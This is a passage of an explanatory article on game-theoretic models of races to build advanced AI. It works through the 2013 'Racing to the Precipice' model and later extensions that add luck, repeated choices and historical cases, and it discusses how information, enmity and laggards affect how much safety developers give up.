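# Later models of the AI race: uncertainty, spillovers and regulation

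## What did the 2013 race model show, and what did it leave out?

In an AI race, developers compete to be the first to build a powerful form of artificial intelligence, and the precautions that make the technology safe also slow them down. Much of the mathematical work on such races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The report showed that teams who all want to avoid a disaster can still cause one with high probability, even when each acts sensibly on its own. Researchers have since changed the model's assumptions a few at a time by letting luck decide some races, letting players watch each other over time, letting risks and discoveries spread between developers, and adding regulators.

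AI laboratories now face this problem in practice. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories said that competitive pressure keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios (2026) described their position as a prisoner's dilemma.

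### A two-player example

Game theory studies situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers expressing how much each player values each outcome. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose between careful and fast development. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

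| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by going fast and 2 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by being careful.

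An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In the table, "both fast" is an equilibrium, but "both careful" is not, because either laboratory could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by going fast. If the two 3s were 1s instead, so that outrunning a careful rival brought no special reward, "both careful" would be an equilibrium too. Game theorists call that version the stag hunt.

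The table lists assumed payoffs for only two levels of care. Armstrong and colleagues instead derived the payoffs from a description of the race and let each team choose its level of safety on a continuous scale.

### How the 2013 model works

Each of n teams has a capability c, meaning how good it is at building the technology before accounting for safety precautions. Capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and independent of the other teams' capabilities. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.

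The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a disaster occurs with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0.

Enmity, e, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret the values in between as proportions, so e = 0.4 means that another firm's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

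μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 on average, so recklessness seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal in capability and the more reckless one wins almost every time. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

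Safety lowers a team's chance of winning in this model, but it also makes winning worth more. If a team wins with s = 0, disaster is certain and the win is worth nothing. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of 2015 reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that in such races a contestant will often accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for a prize worth having. In equilibrium, teams balance the chance of winning against the risk of disaster, and the balance depends on what they know.

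### When nobody knows anyone's capability

In the no-information case, teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their staff and funding but not how hard the problem was. Because no team has information that distinguishes it from the others, all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

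Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The wider the spread of capabilities, the fewer rivals a small gain in score will overtake.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which equals es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε·es/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
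4. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n.

Solving for s gives

s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1, which the teams reach once μ is at least en. The disaster risk is 1 − s. If the common safety level were above μ/(en), the gain from cutting would exceed the loss and each team would trim a little. Below it, each would do better by adding some safety back.

### When each team knows only itself

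Under private information each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's, so its safety level can depend on x. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which a more capable team always has a higher score. A team with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the gain from a small cut against the loss, as before, gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

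again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take the risks. A team that will probably lose gives up little by cutting safety, because its safety matters only if it wins.

Stronger teams also use part of their advantage for safety, which pushes all the scores closer together. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so scores spread over half the range that capabilities do, and a given cut in safety moves a team ahead of twice as many possible rivals. As a result, when e is at most 1, private information never makes a team more careful than it would be with no information. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of μ/(en − e + 1), which is no higher than the μ/(en) that uninformed teams choose.

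To get the overall risk, one averages over the capability of the winner, who is the best of n teams and has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1). The disaster risk is

1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

### When everyone knows everything

Under public information all capabilities are common knowledge, and what counts is the gap Δ between the leader and the second-ranked team. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the laggard must go below s − Δ, so a win would bring the laggard less than s − Δ. Staying behind brings it (1 − e)s. The challenge is not worth making as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps the laggard from challenging:

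s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least e.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) solves a more general model that contains the 2013 model as a limiting case. It also gives the laggard's choice of safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. At maximum enmity, the laggard therefore takes no precautions, and a leader who is ahead by 0.2 must hold its own safety level down to 0.2 to stay in front.

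The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), and the disaster risk is

1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is below e, and

1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

The extra term corrects for leads larger than e, which cannot push safety above 1.

### A worked example

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses s = 1.5/2 = 0.75 when it has no information, and the risk is 25%. With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. With public information, the average lead is 0.5, which would again give a risk of 50%, but the correction adds 0.125/6.75, or about 0.02, raising the risk to about 52%.

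With five teams, the safety level without information drops to 1.5/5 = 0.3, a risk of 70%. Under private information, the most capable of the five teams has an average capability of 1.25. Dividing that by 5 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a risk of 75%. Under public information, the average lead is also 0.25 and the correction is negligible, so the risk is also 75%. The table adds three more cases from the same formulas.

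| Teams | Enmity e | Weight of skill μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every one of these cases the most capable team wins, as it would if nobody had cut safety, so cutting it improves no team's position. The teams' own losses can be worked out from Bova and colleagues' formula for expected payoffs. Before anyone's capability is settled, each of two teams has an even chance of winning, and at e = 1 its expected payoff is half the expected safety. In the first row that is 0.375 with no information, 0.25 with private information and about 0.24 with public information. If both teams were bound to complete safety, each would expect 0.5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams do worse than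 if they had cooperated, although here they give up only part of the expected safety.

### Four conclusions

**Risk falls when skill matters more.** Doubling μ from 1.5 to 3 removes the risk in the no-information case and cuts it to 15% and 30% in the other two. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much about μ, since the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches where taking risks adds little speed.

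**Risk rises with enmity.** Halving enmity (e) in the first row lowers the three risks from 25%, 50% and 52% to 0%, 33% and 30%. The authors thought enmity was easier to work on than μ. They mentioned reducing it by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging into joint projects.

**Risk usually rises with the number of teams.** When teams have no information, going from two teams to five nearly triples the risk in the example. Extra teams can lower the risk only when information is private and μ is high. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging groups to merge, and saw a case for splitting them up only in very specific situations.

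**Risk usually rises with information.** This result surprised the authors, who class it as an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing something. The no-information case is always the safest of the three. Public information is safer than private information in the last two rows of the table, where enmity is lower, but private information is safer at high μ. Under private information, a dangerous winner must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so the chance of danger shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, danger requires only that the second team be close behind the first, and the chance of that shrinks as 1/μ.

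The fourth conclusion needs care because it combines two kinds of knowledge. In the first row of the table, the risk rises by 25 percentage points when teams learn their own capability, and by only 2 more when they learn each other's. Secrecy between laboratories could at most prevent the second increase. Preventing the first would require developers not to know their own capability, a condition that Emery-Xu and colleagues treat as a lower bound on what real states know. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams share more knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. They also noted that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

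### What the model leaves out

The 2013 paper presented all this as a simple model and listed several possible refinements in a footnote. When *AI & Society* published it as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), *Racing to the precipice*, the abstract added that the findings point the way to safer development if they persist "in more realistic models and analysis". At least five of the model's simplifications could affect whether they do.

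In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since research involves luck and a slightly weaker team sometimes wins. The assumption matters most under public information, where the leader gives up safety because falling even slightly behind would lose it the race.

Each team makes one choice, at the same time as the others, and cannot change it later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore class the model among static games with once-and-for-all decisions. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others until none wants to reduce it further, but they model only the end point. No team can pause, catch up, or slow down on the condition that its rival does the same.

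The 2013 model assumes that safe success is worth exactly 1 to whichever team achieves it, that all teams agree on this value, and that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. It leaves out uncertainty about whether the technology will be transformative or merely useful. The teams also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings, which is a strong assumption for a technology that does not exist yet.

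In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety counts. A careless team that loses does no harm, and its failed tests carry no risk. No team benefits from another's safety research or other discoveries. The model also assumes that each unit of safety always reduces a team's speed by one unit. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, objected to this in his comments in *Superintelligence 28*. He argued that if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, safety and capability may support each other, and that customers who reward careful firms would have a similar effect. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and was mainly useful for probing assumptions and prompting richer models. The score c − s does seem a poor match for a commercial developer whose product fails when it is unsafe. The objection is weaker for precautions such as a long delay for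 testing before release, which take time whatever customers think of them.

Finally, the model has no regulator, and nobody in it can inspect or fine a team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams on better terms could agree to move away from the equilibrium when the situation is especially dangerous, but they do not model how such an agreement would hold.

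## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

In the 2013 model, where even the smallest lead decides the race, knowing a rival's capability can make the race more dangerous. That might change if luck also affects who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues (published online in 2023 and in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024) added luck to the model and compared the three information cases again. They describe two states racing to build a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon, but the mathematics would apply equally well to two companies.

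### How luck enters the race

Capability (between 0 and μ), safety s, enmity e and the payoffs are as in the 2013 model with two players. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, which the 2013 model calls its score. What changes is the rule for who wins. If the rival's performance is k′, a state wins with probability

exp(mk) / [exp(mk) + exp(mk′)],

where exp is the exponential function. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small lead in performance wins it.

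Dividing top and bottom by exp(mk) turns the formula into 1/[1 + exp(−m(k − k′))], so only the lead k − k′ matters. At m = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, whatever either does. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 10. A state that drops every precaution gains one unit of performance. Against an equally capable rival that keeps all its precautions, it wins 73% of the time at m = 1 and more than 99% at m = 6. So even at the middling values of m used below, a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by dropping precautions.

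In the limit of infinite m, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 once a state's lead turns positive, as in the 2013 model.

Economists call a formula like this a contest success function. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose a version that depends on the difference between the two performances because they think the size of the gap matters in such races. They acknowledge the objection that extra effort brings no diminishing returns under this formula, but reply that states in important races spend heavily anyway. The United States put more than 4% of its federal budget into NASA from 1964 to 1966.

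### No information

If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. If luck plays no part in the race, a state that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. If luck does play a part, the same cut raises that chance by less, because luck decides some of the races that the cut would otherwise have won.

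To measure how much less, let F(c) be the probability that a state's capability, plus the balance of luck between the two states, comes out below c. The cut then raises the chance of winning by ε[F(μ) − F(0)]/μ. The expression in brackets is the probability that luck leaves the total somewhere between the lowest and highest possible capability. It is 1 when there is no luck and shrinks as luck grows. Balancing the gain from the cut against the loss, as in the 2013 model, gives

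s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]),

with the usual ceiling of 1. Take μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for their main comparison. Without luck, s is 0.8 and the disaster risk is 20%. At m = 10 the bracket is about 0.90, which raises s to 0.89 and lowers the risk to about 11%. Once m falls below roughly 4.8, both states choose complete safety.

### Private information

A state that knows its own capability x, but not its rival's, can fit its safety to x. The published solution is

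s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ,

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x and the ceiling is again 1. Without luck, F(c) is just c/μ and the formula reduces to x/(e + 1), the 2013 answer for two teams.

As in the 2013 model, more capable states take more precautions, because a state's precautions matter to it only if it wins the race. Luck reduces this difference between strong and weak states but doesn't eliminate it.

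Emery-Xu and colleagues consider private information the most realistic case for races between states, which tend to guard their programmes closely. The Soviet Union, for example, did its biological weapons work in closed cities that most maps left out and ordinary citizens could not enter.

### Public information

Information is public when states demonstrate what they can do, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, or when spies make secrecy impossible. Each state then responds to the actual gap between its capabilities and its rival's.

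Start with two equally capable states. Each wins half the time, and a cut of ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, the steepest that the contest formula ever gets. A win is worth es more than a loss, so the cut gains mεes/4. It costs ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and its technology is now less safe. Setting the two equal gives

s = 2/(em),

up to the ceiling of 1. At e = 0.9, two evenly matched states choose a safety level of 0.56 when m is 4 and 0.22 when m is 10. Decisiveness and enmity enter as a product, so in a tied race doubling one does as much damage as doubling the other.

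No simple general formula exists for unequal states, but at maximum enmity (e = 1) the same balancing implies that a state's safety is 1 divided by the product of m and its rival's chance of winning. The leader's rival seldom wins, so the leader can be careful. The table shows the resulting disaster risk.

| Gap in capability | m = 4 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
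| 0.5 | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

Close races are dangerous, and uneven ones are much safer because the leader takes more care. At m = 4, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 in a tie to 0.72 at a gap of 0.5 and 1 at a gap of 1. The laggard's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38 and then 0.32, but the laggard also wins less often. At a gap of 1, all of the remaining 15% risk comes from races that a careless laggard wins by luck. The last column shows zero because a laggard that far behind cannot win when luck plays no part.

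### Which kind of ignorance helps?

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this in the no-information and private-information cases wherever the risk is above zero. For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of that case, the risk rises sharply with m, then falls slightly once m passes 20. This fits the table, because luck lowers the risk when states are tied but gives a state that is far behind a chance of winning.

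They also find that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. Whether public information is riskier than private information depends on decisiveness. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier when m is above about 6, and private information is riskier when m is lower. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by the same three researchers (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives expected safety levels on either side of this point. The draft prints the enmity as 0.2, but the numbers only fit 0.9. The next table converts these safety levels into risks and adds the results from the formulas for no information and for the case without luck.

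| Decisiveness | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The order of the two cases changes because luck affects them at different speeds. Under public information, the danger is greatest in near-ties. Safety in a tie is 2/(em), so halving m doubles safety. Under private information, the danger comes from weak states. Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding for them, but it also lets weak and careless states win more often. Emery and colleagues add that a state with private information doesn't learn whether its rival is close or out of reach, so it raises its safety more slowly as luck matters more.

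The reversal is small, however. Private and public information differ by five percentage points at m = 4 and two at m = 7. When luck plays no part, the two are almost exactly equal at these values of μ and e, so the 2013 model gives no reason to prefer secrecy here. In every row, learning one's own capability matters far more than learning a rival's.

The private-information formula also appears to fail when μ approaches zero. Both states then have the same capability and know it, so private and public information should produce the same safety level. At e = 1, however, the public case gives 2/m, while the private formula gives about 1.39/m. The mismatch seems to arise because the derivation lets a rival's safety depend on its luck as well as its capability, even though the rival chooses its safety level before its luck is determined. In this test, the formula makes private information look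 more dangerous than it is. If it does the same at μ = 1.44, the true turning point is below m = 6, or there may be none. The proof that no information is never worse than private information uses the same formula, though the 2013 results establish that ranking separately for races without luck. The results for no information and public information do not depend on the formula.

So the flip at m = 6 is a computed result that needs checking. The finding that luck makes evenly matched states more careful is better supported.

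### Four historical races

To illustrate the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four episodes by what the rivals knew and how far apart they were.

| Episode | Information | Gap with a capable leader | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile race of the 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| South African nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |

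In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out intercontinental missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

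The article's own figures make this doubtful. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew that it was ahead. The episode also depended on a bluff, which the model cannot represent because its states cannot send each other messages. And stockpiling an existing weapon differs from skimping on safety to invent a new one, a distinction the article draws at the outset.

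The space race fits the model better in one respect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower immediately prioritized a delayed satellite project. A rushed test failed in December, and a launch succeeded in January 1958. But a failed rocket mainly harms the country that launches it, whereas a disaster in the model harms both sides equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was less risky overall than many other technology races.

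They see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of openness calming a race, since most states can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. Even countries with the technical means, such as Argentina and Brazil, have held back. But the treaty also offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and states that defy it risk severe retaliation. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technology races, relies mainly on such a trade, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both explanations are consistent with how few states have built the bomb.

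South Africa is the hardest case to classify. It pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the absence of a race to this secrecy, and classify the gap between rivals as small. But South Africa was far behind the superpowers, so that gap does not sound small. Neither does the gap with its other rivals, who, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, did not know how far behind South Africa they were.

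The researchers picked one episode for each combination of information and gap, and another reader could find episodes that fit less well. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build nuclear weapons. But the researchers themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. Better knowledge of the rival did not slow the project down. The four cases illustrate the model, but they are not evidence that it is right.

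### Democracies and autocracies

In the basic model, a disaster is equally bad for every state. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad a disaster is for them relative to the benefit of winning. They suggest that a disaster is worse for democracies, citing research that democracies take more care than autocracies to limit casualties in war.

In all three information cases, a race is safer when the states' average loss from a disaster is higher. A democracy cares more about disasters than an autocracy does, but it expects an autocratic rival to cut corners, so it chooses a lower safety level than it would against another democracy. This makes a race between the two more dangerous than the autocracy's recklessness alone would.

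The mathematics covers only the cost of disaster, and the link between that cost and regime type is an added assumption. A government that cares about casualties among its own soldiers may not care as much about remote technical risks. In the Manhattan Project, the United States, a democracy, went ahead with the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller and some of his colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable.

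### Can anyone measure decisiveness?

If the effect of disclosure depends on m, policymakers need at least a rough idea of its value, but no direct measurement is available. One could estimate m from many races by recording how often leads of various sizes turned into wins, but a race for a transformative technology may happen only once. One would also have to measure how much performance a state gains by dropping all its precautions, because the model uses that gain as the unit for leads.

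Emery-Xu and colleagues propose judging beliefs about m indirectly, since scientists and officials who sound sure of the path ahead probably believe that m is high. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take, and it raised spending sharply while paying relatively less attention to safety. The timing is consistent with an effect of m, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which raised enmity and the value of winning. Those changes would produce the same behaviour at any fixed m.

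For AI, Emery and colleagues suggest that m depends on how many routes lead to the goal. It is high if developers can get there by running known algorithms on more computing power, because a lead in computing power should then translate quite reliably into a win. It is low if they still need new ideas, because a weaker team may find them first. In the model, the sudden, random jumps in AI progress that Nick Bostrom has warned of make a race safer, because nobody can count on a small lead. However, the researchers caution that the model assumes everyone knows what safety work to do, and unpredictable progress could make that less certain too.

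A later model gives a similar result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each either pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Near-equal capabilities favour racing. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty, from 0.1 to 0.2, widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. This measure includes doubt about whether anyone can build the technology at all, which m does not. The agreement between the two models is modest support, since both assume that uncertainty weakens the link between effort and victory.

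The states in these models act on how decisive they believe the race is. In the article, decisiveness is a fixed number, m, that both states know, whereas real governments may disagree about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. They also warn that exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress can by itself raise the danger.

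### What follows for disclosing AI capabilities

The article recommends openness about capabilities while a field is young and progress is uncertain, and privacy once the race is in its final stages or the technology is well understood. Emery and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that if scaling up existing methods will be enough, teams reduce the risk by hiding how well they are doing.

Both halves of this advice rest on comparing private with public information, but the computed differences are small and the formula for private information is doubtful. The size of the gap between developers is a better guide. Two developers who learn that they are nearly level become less careful, especially in a more decisive race, while a leader who learns that it is far ahead can slow down. A regulator has to choose a disclosure rule before anyone knows which situation it will reveal, so it needs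 some view of how close the developers are likely to be.

Leaving disclosure to the developers creates problems too. A developer with a large lead might want to announce it to discourage rivals, and one without a lead might want to pretend to have one, as Khrushchev did. If only clear leaders published their results, silence would suggest a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model fixes in advance what each state knows, and they leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work.

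The danger also depends on who receives the information. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises about AI competition, observes that AI research has become much more secretive and suggests mandatory transparency, if necessary only towards government officials. Reporting to a regulator in confidence avoids the danger of a publicly known tie, as long as rivals don't learn what was reported. That may be hard to ensure, since players in the same exercises very commonly stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or secret algorithms.

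A published test score shows rivals how capable a system is, but doesn't help them build it the way published code can. The model covers only what rivals believe about each other's capabilities, in a race where each side chooses once and cannot react to the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can adjust their speed over time, hiding new capabilities until deployment makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

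## When does a country that is behind cut corners?

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once. A government can also wait and use the time to learn how to make a technology safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which two states repeatedly choose whether to wait. They find that a state that is behind sometimes takes more risk than it would if it caught up, and that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can raise the chance of a disaster.

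### How the race works

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period they decide at the same time whether to wait or deploy the technology. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level.

A state at level 1 can build only a basic version of the technology and does not yet understand it well. A state at level 2 can deploy either an advanced version, which is the strongest it can build, or the basic version, which it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

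Below level 3, an attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version acts first, and the other acts only if the first attempt achieves nothing. If the versions are equally strong, the order is random.

The winner receives 0, the loser receives −e, where e is enmity, and both states receive −1 after a disaster. These are the payoffs of the 2013 model with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same thing in both models. Enmity is always below 1, which makes a disaster worse than losing.

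Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each has a 10% chance per period of moving up. The table gives invented odds, consistent with the model's rules, for a state that gets its turn.

| Attempt | Wins | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, basic version | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Leader, advanced version | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Laggard, basic version | 5% | 15% | 80% |

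### One period of choice

The leader can wait, hoping to reach level 3 and win safely, but the laggard may catch up in the meantime. The basic version offers a 19% chance of winning now at a 1% risk. The advanced version raises the chance of winning to 25% and the risk to 15%. If the laggard waits, the leader does best with the basic version, unless enmity is below about 0.14, in which case the leader prefers to wait too.

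The laggard has a worse menu. Suppose it expects to lose if it does nothing. Winning would then spare it a loss of e, while a disaster would cost it 1 − e more than losing. Deploying is worthwhile if

0.05 × e > 0.15 × (1 − e),

which means an enmity above 0.75. In the full game the laggard might still catch up, so waiting is worth a little more and the threshold rises to about 0.84.

The laggard's ability matters as much as its enmity, because a country with almost no chance of winning has little reason to take the risk. If its chance of winning were 1% instead of 5%, then by the simple calculation it would cut corners only if its enmity were almost 0.94 or higher.

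### What happens when the laggard catches up

A laggard that reaches level 2 can deploy the same basic version at a risk of 1% instead of 15%. For the same example, the next table shows the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster when it starts with one state behind or with both at level 2.

| Enmity | Laggard's choice while behind | Risk with one state behind | Risk when level |
|---|---|---|---|
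| 0.05 | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.12 | Wait | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | Wait | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.9 | Deploy | 30% | 3.7% |

At very low enmity, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology. At moderate enmity, the laggard waits while it is behind but deploys the basic version once it is level, so catching up adds some risk. At an enmity of 0.5 the increase is tiny, because the leader is already deploying its own basic version. At 0.9 the laggard deploys the basic version in every period, and the risk falls steeply if it catches up.

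Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when the well-understood version carries little danger, the strongest version carries an intermediate amount, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. Under these conditions, a race with a laggard is the more dangerous kind only if enmity and the laggard's chance of success are both high.

However, the low risk of a level race in the last row depends on trust. At an enmity of 0.9, each state deploys the basic version only if it expects its rival to do the same. If each expects the other to deploy the advanced version, both do so, and the risk is about 34% whether or not the laggard has caught up. Stafford and colleagues choose to report the safest equilibrium in each situation, and acknowledge that real states may fail to reach it.

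### Why the leader may take more risk too

A laggard that gambles exposes the leader to disaster as well as defeat. The leader can reduce this threat by trying to end the race first. In the illustration, switching from the basic to the advanced version lowers the chance that the laggard gets a turn in a given period from 90% to 60%, but the leader's own attempt carries a 15% risk.

With the numbers above, the leader does not switch. It would switch if learning were slower, at 1% per period, and the risk of using the strongest available version were 14% instead of 15%. Mastery would then be a long way off, and the leader would face many more of the laggard's gambles while waiting for it. At an enmity of 0.9, switching would bring the overall risk to about 42%, compared with 36% if the leader kept to the basic version.

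Economists find similar behaviour in contests without any shared danger. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) analyses two contestants who can progress steadily or gamble. The one behind gambles no matter how poor the average return, until it is so far behind that it gives up. If the average return is somewhat better than that of steady progress, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to giving up, to drive it out. This motive differs from preventing a rival's accident, but it also makes the leader less cautious. In an exploratory analysis, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that people playing an AI-race game also tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

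### Why a close race is not always the most dangerous

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, if capabilities are public, the danger is greatest when countries are tied. A country that is behind does no harm by being reckless, because it never wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a country that is behind can still win or cause a disaster.

A laggard's chance of winning by luck would not alone make a close race safe. Laggards can also win by luck in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and evenly matched states are still especially dangerous there. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, knowledge also makes deployment safer, so a state that catches up can achieve the same performance at a lower risk and has less need to gamble.

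The small number of options probably matters too. In the 2013 model, tied teams can get ahead by giving up a little safety, and each cut encourages another. In the illustration, a tied state can outdo its rival only by raising its risk from 1% to 15%, which is too large an increase to be worthwhile. If there were many options in between, some of the pressure to cut safety might return. Stafford and colleagues note that with only three knowledge levels, they can compare a gap only with an exact tie, though they think states may become more careful as a gap narrows.

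In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. When the gap is wider, the leader pauses under some conditions while the laggard races. Racing is equally risky for both states in this model, so a laggard does not learn to be safer as it catches up.

Other countries might decide to help a frustrated laggard catch up, or to help the leader get too far ahead to be caught. Stafford and colleagues mention both options but warn against using either as a general rule. Helping a weak laggard could turn it into a capable one that is still behind, which is the dangerous case. They think reducing enmity may work better, since in their model higher enmity never lowers the risk.

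### When a safer technology raises the risk

Drivers may respond to safer cars by driving faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of a safety improvement. In a technology race, a safety improvement may lead states to deploy a powerful version of the technology that they had considered too dangerous.

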